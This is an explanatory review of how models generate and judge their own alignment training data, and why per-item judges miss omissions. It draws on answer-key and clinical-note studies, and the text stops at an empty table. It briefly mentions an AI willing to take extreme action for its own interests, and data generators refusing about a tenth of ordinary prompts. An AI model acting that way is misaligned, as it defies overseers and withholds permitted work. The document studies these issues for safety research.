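# Why item-by-item judging misses omissions in self-generated alignment data

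## How models write their own alignment data and how it is checked

Alignment data is the examples and documents that developers use to train a language model's values and conduct, as opposed to its skills. A typical example is a short conversation in which a user asks for help hiding a mistake from an auditor, and the assistant declines and suggests a way to own up to it. Training on thousands of these makes the model more likely to act the same way when a real user makes a similar request. Some alignment data consists of ranked answers, where training pushes the model towards the better one, and some is plain prose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their own specification, the written statement of how they should behave, before training them on any example conversations.

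Early alignment training relied on human graders. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift towards using models as graders, which developers adopted to reduce cost and variability. Models now also write much of the data. Anthropic reports that its Claude models use their constitution, a long document about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, to write conversations and responses and to rank responses for training later models.

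Developers have models write alignment data partly because they need so much of it. For a single experiment on small models, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, produced about 18,000 documents, or some 45 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of several hundred novels. Another reason is control over the data. *SpecAlign* (2026) samples subsets of the rules in OpenAI's published model specification to make new specifications, then uses several interacting models to draw out answers that break the rules, each paired with an answer that complies. A developer who changes a rule can run the process again.

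The generator is the model that writes the examples. A judge is a person or model that scores, accepts, rejects or criticises them. The generator and the judge are often copies of the same model.

### From written principles to training examples

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and then revises it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) applies this procedure to 2,000 prompts from an existing dataset of requests that tend to provoke unsafe behaviour. Many current pipelines have the model invent the situations as well as the answers.

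Lowet and Kurzeja describe such a pipeline in detail, adapted from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generated, rewrote and scored the data. It first extracted principles from the 39 sections of Claude's constitution. One sentence steered the extraction by naming the behaviour that the data should counteract, an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". As a result, the principles clustered around oversight, honesty and self-interest, which determined much of what the advice conversations would be about.

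The model derived ten types of situation from each of 40 principles, then ten concrete scenarios for each type, for 4,000 scenarios in all. In a typical scenario, a user asks an assistant for advice and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight.

The model wrote the user's message and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the assistant), then sampled a trial response. A fresh copy of the model used that response to identify what was unrealistic about the prompt, and rewrote the prompt. The model then answered the new prompt with the relevant section of the constitution in its instructions. Finally, another fresh copy read the whole transcript alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

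A model then scored each conversation out of ten for alignment and for realism, and flagged refusals and the names of AI products. Lowet and Kurzeja kept conversations that scored at least nine for alignment and eight for realism, and further filters removed placeholder text, invented links and overused stock phrases. Of the 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 became training conversations. The training set combined these with about 16,300 short stories from a similar process.

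Other teams use variations of the same basic method. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common pattern as splitting one specification into target values and using many documents to reinforce each value. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts from hand-written constitutions for 11 personas, generates pairs of better and worse answers, and adds introspective text. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a model brainstorms 100 conversation domains for a value, writes queries and answers for them, and retries until it has exactly 5,000 examples, so every dataset is the same size regardless of what it omits.

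In Lowet and Kurzeja's pipeline, the generator refused to draft about a tenth of the advice prompts, and these dropped out before reaching the scorer. When it refused a story prompt, such as one for a tale about utilitarian reasoning over a pathogen, they passed the prompt to an older model. The refusals were probably not spread evenly across subjects.

### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is something wrong in what the generator wrote, such as a false statement or dangerous advice. An error of omission is something the generator should have written but did not. Omissions can occur at three levels, and a judge's chance of noticing them differs at each.

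The smallest omission is a consideration missing from a single response. For example, a nurse asks whether to report a colleague who skips hand-washing, and the answer weighs friendship against professional duty but doesn't mention the patients. A careful reader might notice this because they can read the flawed answer.

A dataset can also lack a whole kind of situation. Suppose it holds a thousand conversations about honesty with adults and none in which a child asks whether a dead pet is coming back. All thousand may be excellent, so a judge who reviews them one at a time can correctly approve each one and still miss the omission.

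The hardest gap to notice is a missing value conflict, where a dataset has no examples of a situation in which two particular legitimate values cannot both be fully honoured. A dataset might have plenty of examples about honesty and plenty about privacy, but none in which a truthful answer to one person would expose another person's secret. Counting the examples for each value would not reveal this gap. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with 40 principles making 780 pairs. Lowet and Kurzeja's plan allots 100 scenarios to each principle and none to any particular pair, so a given conflict appears only if a scenario happens to bring in the second principle.

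### Precision, recall and coverage

Two measures from information retrieval, precision and recall, capture the difference. Precision is the share of the generator's output that is correct or belongs. Recall is the share of what should be there that the generator produced. If *G* is the set of things produced and *R* is the set that should be there, precision is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*| and recall is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.

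Suppose a team writes a reference list, separate from any item under review, of ten kinds of situation its honesty data should include. The generator writes eight examples. Two are faulty, and the other six are sound and each match a different entry on the list. Precision, the share of examples that are sound, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of entries matched by a sound example, is 6/10, or 60%. If a perfect judge rejects the two faulty examples, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because rejecting examples can never fill in missing entries. If a judge also rejects one sound example by mistake, precision is still 100% and recall falls to 50%.

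Coverage applies the same idea to a whole dataset. It is the share of the relevant kinds of situation, viewpoint or value conflict that the dataset contains. If a dataset contains six of ten relevant kinds, its coverage is 60%, and it stays at 60% even if the generator writes 600 more good examples of those six. Coverage also depends on which kinds are listed as relevant. Against a list of twenty kinds, the same dataset would cover 30%.

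Unlike rejection, rewriting can raise recall within an answer. For example, a model that revises the nurse's answer can mention the patients that the original left out. But it cannot supply the missing conversation with the child, because it only improves existing text.

Song states this limit formally. Each training instance consists of a prompt *x*, a set of candidate responses *y* and preference signals *s*, which the evaluator produces from *x* and *y*. Song argues that no evaluator, however sophisticated, can extract a meaningful signal from an uninformative set of candidates, so one of the survey's design principles is "Coverage Precedes Optimization". Song's argument concerns the responses to a given prompt, but it also applies to the prompts themselves, because the evaluator cannot score responses to a prompt that the generator cannot produce.

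### What the checks look for

The checking of one medical dataset is a well-documented example of item-by-item judging, in which each example is checked by itself. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of medical questions and answers, most of it synthetic. The corpus trains clinical skill more than values, but the checks are of the same type as those for alignment data. One clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected ten. The clinician flagged four kinds of fault, all in text that was present: ten ambiguous questions, six factual errors, four unsafe recommendations and four hallucinations, with some items carrying more than one flag.

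On the same 60 items, two model judges each found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations, though these counts are too small to give reliable estimates of the true rates. In a broader screen on five quality criteria, one judge caught nine of the ten rejected items but also failed 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. The other caught eight and failed 11. One of the criteria is "clarity and completeness", so an answer could lose marks for leaving something out, but nothing in the scheme could detect a question missing from the corpus.

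A different review in the same project did find a problem of that sort. Before generating the final data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed draft prompts and sample questions to four clinicians, whose experience included global health and humanitarian response. The panel narrowed an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, because it could backfire in low-resource settings, and removed US-centric phrasing. The original instruction might have kept a whole class of treatments out of the corpus without making any single item wrong. The clinicians reviewed the generator's instructions, and they knew from outside the data how medicine is practiced elsewhere.

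Filters can also create gaps. The project dropped 16,420 multiple-choice questions with human-supplied answers because the model that wrote the training answers never reached the human-supplied answer in eight attempts. Some of the human-supplied answers may have been wrong, but other questions were probably dropped because they were too hard for the model.

The second audit concerns conduct more directly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains an AI agent to give each subagent, a helper agent it delegates work to, only the files and tools that subagent needs. The pipeline generated 4,413 trajectories, or records of complete runs. A model judge applied four pass-or-fail checks: whether the agent delivered what the task required, respected protected files, behaved naturally, and ran the software package the task called for. It found at least one failure in 1,542 trajectories, and the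 remaining 2,871 became training data.

Training on filtered data raised the share of appropriate workspace permissions from 35.4% in the untrained model to 59.5%, while training on unfiltered data lowered it to 30.5%.

The most common failure, with 895 cases, was an "incorrect or incomplete deliverable", so this judge did catch omissions, at least within an item. In one rejected run, the agent had to schedule social media posts and report the connected profiles, the posts and the resulting queue. The agent could not log in and submitted a report with all three lists empty. The task description specified what the report should contain, which gave the judge a list to check it against.

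No such list existed for the dataset as a whole. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that the retained examples span several domains, and that most are in software engineering, data analytics, or security and compliance. But this breakdown covers only what the pipeline generated and kept, so a domain the generator never covered would not appear in it. A second model judge agreed with the first on 91% of a sample of 100 trajectories, which suggests the verdicts are reliable but doesn't show whether any domains are missing.

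Lowet and Kurzeja's diversity statistics have the same limit. They found no near-duplicates, and when they sorted the advice conversations into 50 clusters by vocabulary, the largest held 5.1% of them. These results show that the conversations differ from one another. They also found that 33.6% of the system prompts opened with the same label, "Deployment context:", and cut such phrases to under 1% of records. Item-by-item judging would have passed every one of those prompts, since the label is harmless in any single prompt. Counting across the corpus revealed the repetition because the repeated phrase was present in the text.

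In Kutasov and colleagues' pipeline for synthetic documents, the reviewing model is instructed not to penalise a document for lack of thoroughness, since each one should cover only a small part of the constitution. This is sensible for a single document, but it means that thoroughness has to come from the plan for which documents to write.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that item-by-item judging misses omissions has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that judges cannot find omissions. If that is right, a better judge will not help, and the effort should go into planning what to generate. The weak form is that judges may find some omissions but cannot certify that there are none. If only the weak form is right, a more capable judge, or one with better instructions, could close many of the gaps.

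The 895 rejected deliverables are evidence against the strong form of the claim when an item comes with its own list of requirements. It is less clear whether judges can manage without such a list, or whether anyone can do the same for situations and value conflicts.

An omission in the data does not always leave a gap in the model's behaviour, because training can generalise. Lowet and Kurzeja's data contained no harmful requests and no jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards), but training on the constitution-based data raised the rate at which models withstood multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points, and by about 30 when they subtracted the effects of training on a value-free control corpus. However, someone has to think of the missing situations and test the model in them to find out which omissions are harmless.

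Eight cases help decide between the two forms: two sets of experiments on reviewers, a gap in one laboratory's safety training, a survey of human preferences, and four attempts to plan or check a dataset as a whole.

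## Why reviewing an answer key does not reveal what it lacks

When a judge accepts some examples and rejects others, the proportions of the dataset change. Suppose a generator produces examples of kind *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and the judge accepts that kind at rate *a*(*x*). The share of kind *x* in the kept data is then

*q*(*x*) *a*(*x*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *q*(*x*) *a*(*x*) over all kinds, which is the judge's overall acceptance rate. A kind's share grows if the judge accepts it more often than average, and shrinks if the judge accepts it less often. If *q*(*x*) is zero, the share stays at zero whatever the judge does.

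For example, suppose a generator writes 9,900 ordinary chat cases, 100 cases in which the assistant uses tools, and no whistleblowing cases, in which the assistant discovers wrongdoing and must decide whether to report it. The judge accepts 90% of the chat cases and 50% of the tool-use cases. That leaves 8,910 chat cases, 50 tool-use cases and no whistleblowing cases, so tool use falls from 1% to 0.56% of the set. A second pass at the same rates would cut it to 0.31%. A judge that accepted every tool-use case and only 10% of the chat cases would raise tool use to about 9%, but the set would still contain no whistleblowing cases.

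In practice, a language model gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which derives a formula of the same form for training on rewards, points out that a possible answer can still be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. The chance of seeing at least one example in *n* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If a generator writes a whistleblowing case once in 100,000 attempts on average, 10,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing one. A team that finds none in 10,000 can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. More sampling will therefore fill some gaps, but it will take a very large number of samples.

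### Unequal acceptance and rewriting

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) measured unequal acceptance rates in synthetic programming data. Models wrote the problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers kept a solution only if it passed every test. As they raised the number of tests from one to four, hard problems dropped out faster than easy ones. Going from one test to two improved the model trained on the data by about three percentage points, but adding more tests made it worse. In a separate comparison with a looser pass mark, data weighted towards hard problems beat data weighted towards easy ones by six points. The strict filter probably discarded some of the most useful examples.

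The effect can build up when a model trains on its own filtered output. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that models sample too much from easy questions, and that solutions to hard ones almost vanish over repeated rounds. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) derives conditions under which retraining on filtered data improves a model. These conditions depend partly on how biased and selective the verifier is.

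Unlike filtering, rewriting can turn an example of one kind into an example of another. A reviser could add a forged safety certificate to a chat about an office job, making it a whistleblowing case. The final data can then include a kind of example that the generator never produced. But the reviser has to come up with the forged certificate, and if it is a copy of the generator, it will probably do so about as rarely as the generator would. The same goes for a critic that follows a planning stage, as in the taxonomy-based generator Simula.

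*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested a model on arithmetic problems after reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of solutions it used. The model completed certain alternative types of solution in only 1.8% of attempts on its own, but in 21.2% when the experimenters supplied only the opening step. It often failed to start solutions that it could have completed. For alignment data, the equivalent of the opening step would be an instruction that names the missing kind of situation, and someone can write that instruction only if they know the situation is missing.

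### What a perfect reviewer could establish

An answer key is a list of every acceptable answer to a question. Models now write these keys, which other programs use to grade answers or reward a model during training. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models write keys with how well they judge one candidate answer at a time.

In one test, models received 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 when it judged the words one by one, but only 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. Both scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect answer. A reviewer who looks for missing entries has to do something close to listing, the task models did worse at.

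Another test asked for synonyms, with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, as the reference list. One question asked for words meaning "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", for which WordNet lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". A 14-billion-parameter model's answer key included "archetype" and "original", along with "copy", "master", "template" and several others, but not "pilot". A reviewer reading that key can question "copy", but would have to think of "pilot" independently to notice that it is missing.

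Chen and colleagues generalize this argument in their Observation 2. Let *R* be the complete set of acceptable answers, *G* the key the model wrote, and *V* the set of all possible candidates. Suppose the reviewer can use a perfect oracle to check whether any given candidate belongs to *R*, but has too few queries to check every candidate outside the key. The reviewer also doesn't know how many entries *R* has or what categories it spans.

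The reviewer can easily find the wrong entries, *G* \ *R*, by asking about each entry in turn. But two possible complete sets, *R*₁ and *R*₂, can agree about everything in the key and differ outside it. In the synonym example, *R*₁ could be "archetype" and "original", and *R*₂ could be the same two words plus "pilot". Unless the reviewer happens to name a candidate on which the two sets differ, the oracle's answers will be the same for both, so the reviewer can't tell which set is the true one and therefore can't certify that the key is complete.

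A similar result holds for neural samplers, networks that learn to draw samples from a known probability distribution (the target). *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) proves that a common quality score, computed on the sampler's own output, can be perfect even when the sampler misses part of the target. A sampler that reproduces 60% of the target exactly and never samples the rest still gets a perfect score of 1.

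Chen and colleagues set three limits on their argument. First, it shows only that a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing. A reviewer may still find a particular omission by suggesting a candidate that turns out to belong. Because the argument is about information, it applies to people as much as to language models. Second, outside information can reveal a gap. A reviewer who knows that the key should have ten entries can tell that a key with eight is incomplete, but still has to find the missing two. Such information is often unavailable when the complete set is what the model is trying to write. Third, a reviewer who suggests new entries can introduce new errors.

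The consequence for repeated review is their equation 4. If *D* is the set of wrong entries that a reviewer finds in round *t*, the next version of the key is

*G*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ \ *D*ₜ

Precision rises or stays the same and recall does not change, as with the rejected examples in the honesty data. The set of missing entries, *R* \ *G*, is the same after every round, so a perfect reviewer of the synonym key would remove "copy" and the other wrong words but would not add "pilot".

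### Planting errors in complete keys

To test how a model reviews answer keys, Chen and colleagues took 240 synonym keys from WordNet and made three versions of each. One was complete and correct, one had two wrong words added, and one had two valid words removed. They asked the model to criticise each key and list which words to remove and which to add. They counted a planted error as caught only if the model named that word under the right heading. They used the complete and correct keys to measure how often the model made unnecessary changes.

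| Reviewer (Qwen2.5) | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries recovered | Removals per correct key | Additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but recovered only 10–15% of the missing ones. They added about one word to each correct key, but rarely added the missing words to incomplete keys. The largest model recovered more of the missing entries, but it also added more than five unsupported words to each correct key.

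Chen and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, with both the synonym keys and the keys for the 15-word lists. It recovered 57% of the missing synonyms and 64% of the missing list words, far more than the smaller Qwen models did. But it also suggested additions to 84% of the correct synonym keys and 54% of the correct word-list keys.

To allow for these false alarms, they subtracted the rate of unneeded edits from the rate at which the model caught planted errors. On the word lists, the difference was +0.30 for wrong entries and +0.09 for missing ones, though the +0.09 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the synonyms, it was +0.20 for wrong entries and −0.27 for missing ones.

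This correction is rough. The model gets credit only for naming the exact word the researchers removed, but any unneeded addition counts against it. A score of −0.27 therefore does not mean GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so a few of the additions counted as unneeded were probably correct. The word lists avoid this second problem. In that task, the reviewer could see all 15 words and could in principle have checked each one, so Observation 2 doesn't explain its mistakes. They reflect this model's performance, and a better model or method could reduce them.

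A reviewer that finds more than half of what is missing could be useful despite many false alarms, as long as something else can filter them out. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could filter its own suggestions. The model answered each question ten times, with some randomness to vary the answers. It then judged each word from the pooled answers separately and kept the ones it accepted. Chen and colleagues predicted that this would close the gap between judging and listing.

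The prediction failed. For three of four model sizes, the repaired keys scored lower than keys from a single attempt, and for the fourth the scores were about equal. Ten attempts together produced at most 55% of the acceptable answers. The model also checked its own suggestions poorly. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the check raised precision from 6% to 17% but cut recall from 52% to 39% because it also removed correct answers. This experiment tested a model checking itself, and Chen and colleagues note that other work has improved model-written tests by adding training, outside signals or several models.

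They also report results from a real product that had used ten different models to produce 43,227 scored school test items. Fill-in-the-blank questions needed a complete list of acceptable answers. Among the failures in that format, a commercial model used as the grader attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The product already had a review stage, in which a model looked for errors in each draft key. Over successive rounds, the number of wrong entries fell but the number of omissions rose.

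The ratio is weak evidence, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When the same grader re-examined fill-in items it had marked as failed, it repeated its verdict only 25% of the time, and nobody independently checked its diagnoses. But if even some of the 316 diagnoses are correct, judges can sometimes notice omissions, contrary to the strong form of the claim.

### What the argument leaves out

Equation 4 assumes that reviewers remove only wrong entries, but real reviewers also remove correct ones. In the planted-error test, the 7-billion-parameter model marked about two entries for removal from each correct key, and those keys had only three to eight entries. Real review can therefore make omissions worse. This fits the school test items better than equation 4 does, because omissions increased in that system and the equation predicts that they stay constant.

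Other results make the problem look easier to solve. When Chen and colleagues asked small Qwen models to write a short program that tests whether a word fits the rule, instead of listing the words, the programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The models could express the rule but were bad at listing the words that fit it. Letting models reason before answering had a similar effect. GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96, which left a small gap.

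Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had no short rule to apply. Chen and colleagues asked the same two models to write tests that should accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its score for judging solutions directly, and did not help GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues did not try reasoning on the synonym task. They also measured only how well models write keys and tests, so their results do not show how well a reasoning model would review someone else's.

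The programming results also show a different failure. The tests that models wrote were usually too strict because they contained invented requirements. For badly formed input, one suite required an error message that the task description never mentioned, so it rejected the official solution. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the tests accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions to one set of problems. This failure is closer to a low acceptance rate *a*(*x*) than to an entry missing from a list, and Chen and colleagues do not extend their findings about review to it.

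They fixed this by discarding any test suite that rejected a solution already known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it meant discarding between 61% and 95% of the suites. Developers of alignment data could similarly give the judge a few good examples of rare kinds and count how many it accepts. That would measure *a*(*x*) only for the kinds they thought to include.

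All of these tasks are about words, numbers or code, so applying the results to alignment data is an inference. A word either contains a double letter or doesn't, but people can disagree about which moral situations a dataset ought to cover. Omissions are probably harder to find in alignment data because there is no oracle or agreed complete set to check against. However, a dataset only needs to cover enough kinds of situation for the model to behave well in the others, and a reviewer who names a broad missing category might fix many gaps at once.

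A short rule may be enough for parts of the problem. For example, once a team has a list of principles, a program can produce every pair, so nobody has to think of each one. But no equally simple program can produce the list itself or decide which pairs lead to realistic conflicts.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether mistakes in a key matter once a model trains on it. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote keys for 2,400 synonym questions, which contained about half of the words that WordNet accepts. A smaller model rewarded using those keys then gave an accepted word 73% of the time, compared with 91% for a copy rewarded using WordNet's own lists. On a number task where the written keys had 93% recall, the gap was only 1.9 percentage points.

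Most of the damage came from wrong entries in the keys. The model did not stop using the words that the keys left out, which made up about 12% of its accepted answers after training, compared with 11% before. Chen and colleagues had predicted that it would stop, and with longer training it still might. For now, the result is a small piece of evidence that a model can keep a behaviour that its training data does not reward.

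The study's main limitation is that Chen and colleagues did not tell reviewers how many entries a key should have, give them a checklist of categories, or let them search for outside material. They say that doing so could shrink the difference between how well reviewers find wrong entries and how well they find missing ones. Judges looking for missing facts in clinical notes have an advantage here, because what happened in the consultation limits what the note could have left out.

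### Deleting rare topics by mistake

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how cleaning can affect coverage in real alignment data. Song, Watson and colleagues looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs, each made up of a conversation, two possible replies and a human label for the better one.

For each pair, they found the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts. They showed these to a model one at a time as examples and measured how each changed the model's confidence in the pair's label. They then used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each of the 8,500 most unusual pairs with the similar conversation that contradicted it most. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the comparisons.

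An example from the test data shows the sort of error the method finds. A user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive, and the human label favours a reply that suggests trying to drive first over one that suggests a bus or an Uber. In the nearby conversation, a user asks for help cheating out of a drunk-driving charge, and the label correctly favours a refusal. Comparing neighbours found many errors that scoring each pair alone would have missed. In one large group of mislabelled pairs, simpler filters that scored pairs individually missed over 99%.

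The method is weaker on rare topics. A prompt about an unusual subject has no close neighbours, so the examples it gets are about something else, and a correct label can look wrong. Song and colleagues warn that deleting pairs on this basis could remove rare but legitimate topics. They therefore scored each prompt by how seldom it was another prompt's neighbour, and exempted the 2,409 most isolated prompts, about 1.5% of the data, from deletion. Gemini judged the labels wrong for only 39 of those prompts, so the exemption kept few apparent errors.

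They also deleted the 8,344 unusual pairs without consulting Gemini, including 4,969 that Gemini had found consistent, and trained a model on the remaining data. The loss did not show up in the overall score. On a corrected version of the test set, the model agreed with the labels 69.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a model trained on the original data and 69.8% for one trained on data with repaired labels. An average over a test set from the same source is a poor measure of performance on rare topics, because few of the test questions concern them.

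It is unclear how much the exemption mattered. Based on the figures, it saved about 150 of the 8,500 unusual pairs, so the method had flagged around 6% of the rare prompts, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. Song and colleagues did not train a model without the exemption, so they did not measure the effect of deleting those prompts. The exemption also protects only prompts already in the dataset, so it cannot help with topics that nobody raised.

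## Judges looking for missing facts in clinical notes

A judge is most likely to notice an omission when it can see the material that the text should have covered. A clinical note summarises a consultation, so a judge with the transcript could in principle find every fact that the note leaves out.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and simpler test, gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this easily, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 score of only 71.2%.

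The same models were much better at finding additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting text, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when text was deleted.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models use earlier parts of their input. Attention works by matching against "keys" that correspond to pieces of text, and a deleted line has no key to match. When they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows where the gap is, so it would probably help whatever the cause. Judges can't use such markers in practice, because someone would have to know where the gaps are to place them.

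The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists 14 models with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top, so its scores are a poor guide to models released since.

More recent models show a related weakness with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 452 pictures from which an essential part had been removed. The models detected the removal in 40–70% of cases, but answered correctly on 94–99.8% of the original pictures.

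### Building notes with a known gap

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automated check is a model judge that reads the transcript and note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these judges can detect omissions.

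Researchers at Composo, which builds evaluation tools commercially, carried out the study. They designed the method they recommend, and one of the judges they compared it with comes from Composo's production system. They released the test notes, the prompts and the judges' outputs, so other researchers can check the results.

The test needed notes with a known missing fact. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, which researchers often use as the standard for grading AI scribes. Fox and colleagues had a model check 98 of these notes against the consultation transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. It found an average of 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one.

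Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the British notes. In other cases, a tentative remark had become a definite diagnosis. The figure of 98 out of 98 depends on a single model applying a strict standard, and the British notes are brief by design. But if even half of the discrepancies are real, these notes make a poor reference list, because a scribe that left out the same facts as the clinician would not be penalized.

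Fox and colleagues therefore built a reference list for each consultation from its transcript. A model listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation, and three model critics checked the list. They tested this step on 27 consultations that came with hand-written fact lists. Without seeing those lists, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on them. It also found 13 core facts that the human authors had missed.

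Models then used the fact lists to correct the clinicians' notes, and made a flawed copy of each corrected note by planting one error. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 of the 500 resulting pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. Models also graded how much each fact mattered. A critical fact, such as a drug allergy, is one whose loss could change the patient's care or create a safety risk.

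Deleting a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models checked 126 attempts to remove a fact completely and rejected 55, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues discarded the rejected attempts. They also built pairs in which the main statement of a fact was gone but a fragment or a full restatement remained elsewhere.

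### Eight judges and five remedies

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices. The prompt asked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and in half the designs it also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, with no reasoning and a tight limit on answer length.

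Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its corrected version, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has only one note, with no corrected version to compare it with. Under those conditions, none of the eight judges could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the complete notes. The best scoring design caught only 8.3% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

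These designs included three of the five families of remedy: asking about completeness, using scores and asking eight times. Each helped a little, and together they raised the paired score on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63. But they mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both.

The fourth remedy was to change the wording of the judge's instructions. Composo's production judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it did not help, but adding a request to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues considered usable.

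Finally, they used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts, keeping the versions that scored better on 20 consultations. The gains disappeared on 47 other consultations. One rewritten prompt raised the paired score by 5.2 points on the first set but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on the second.

These failures are partly due to limited reasoning and the use of a single model. When Fox and colleagues let a plain scoring judge reason at length, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out subset of the notes. A Gemini model with one of the original eight prompts caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. A better judge can therefore find more omissions without a new method, but both judges were still much better at finding added or altered content.

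### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results when they asked the judge about specific facts from the transcript, such as "Does the note record the patient's clindamycin allergy?", instead of asking whether anything was missing. The specific question gives the judge a fact to look for in the note, which the general one does not. Taking the facts from the transcript also avoids the obstacle in Chen and colleagues' Observation 2, that a reviewer can only test candidates it can name.

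The pipeline begins with a model that reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 for each note. A second model removes duplicates and facts the transcript does not support, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge checks separately for each fact in the note, and a further check re-examines those it marked absent. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still marked absent after that check.

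This approach caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Among notes that lacked a critical fact, it caught 39.7%. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for.

The list by itself accounted for less than a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues added the list to an ordinary judge's prompt and still asked for a single score, the paired result on the held-out notes rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each entry in a similar list raised it to 0.79. A reference list therefore seems to help much more when the judge must assess each entry separately.

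How the pipeline combines the verdicts also matters. On average, it found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, since one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the share found. At the same false-alarm rate on the held-out notes, a cut-off on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full set, but it also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes often leave out minor details.

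The second version fits into a single prompt. In an early run, GEPA had produced a prompt with instructions for the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. It performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to carry out the instructions. With a large reasoning budget and a rule that flagged any note scoring below 10, it caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline when each consultation has one note, but it outputs only a score.

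| Method | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
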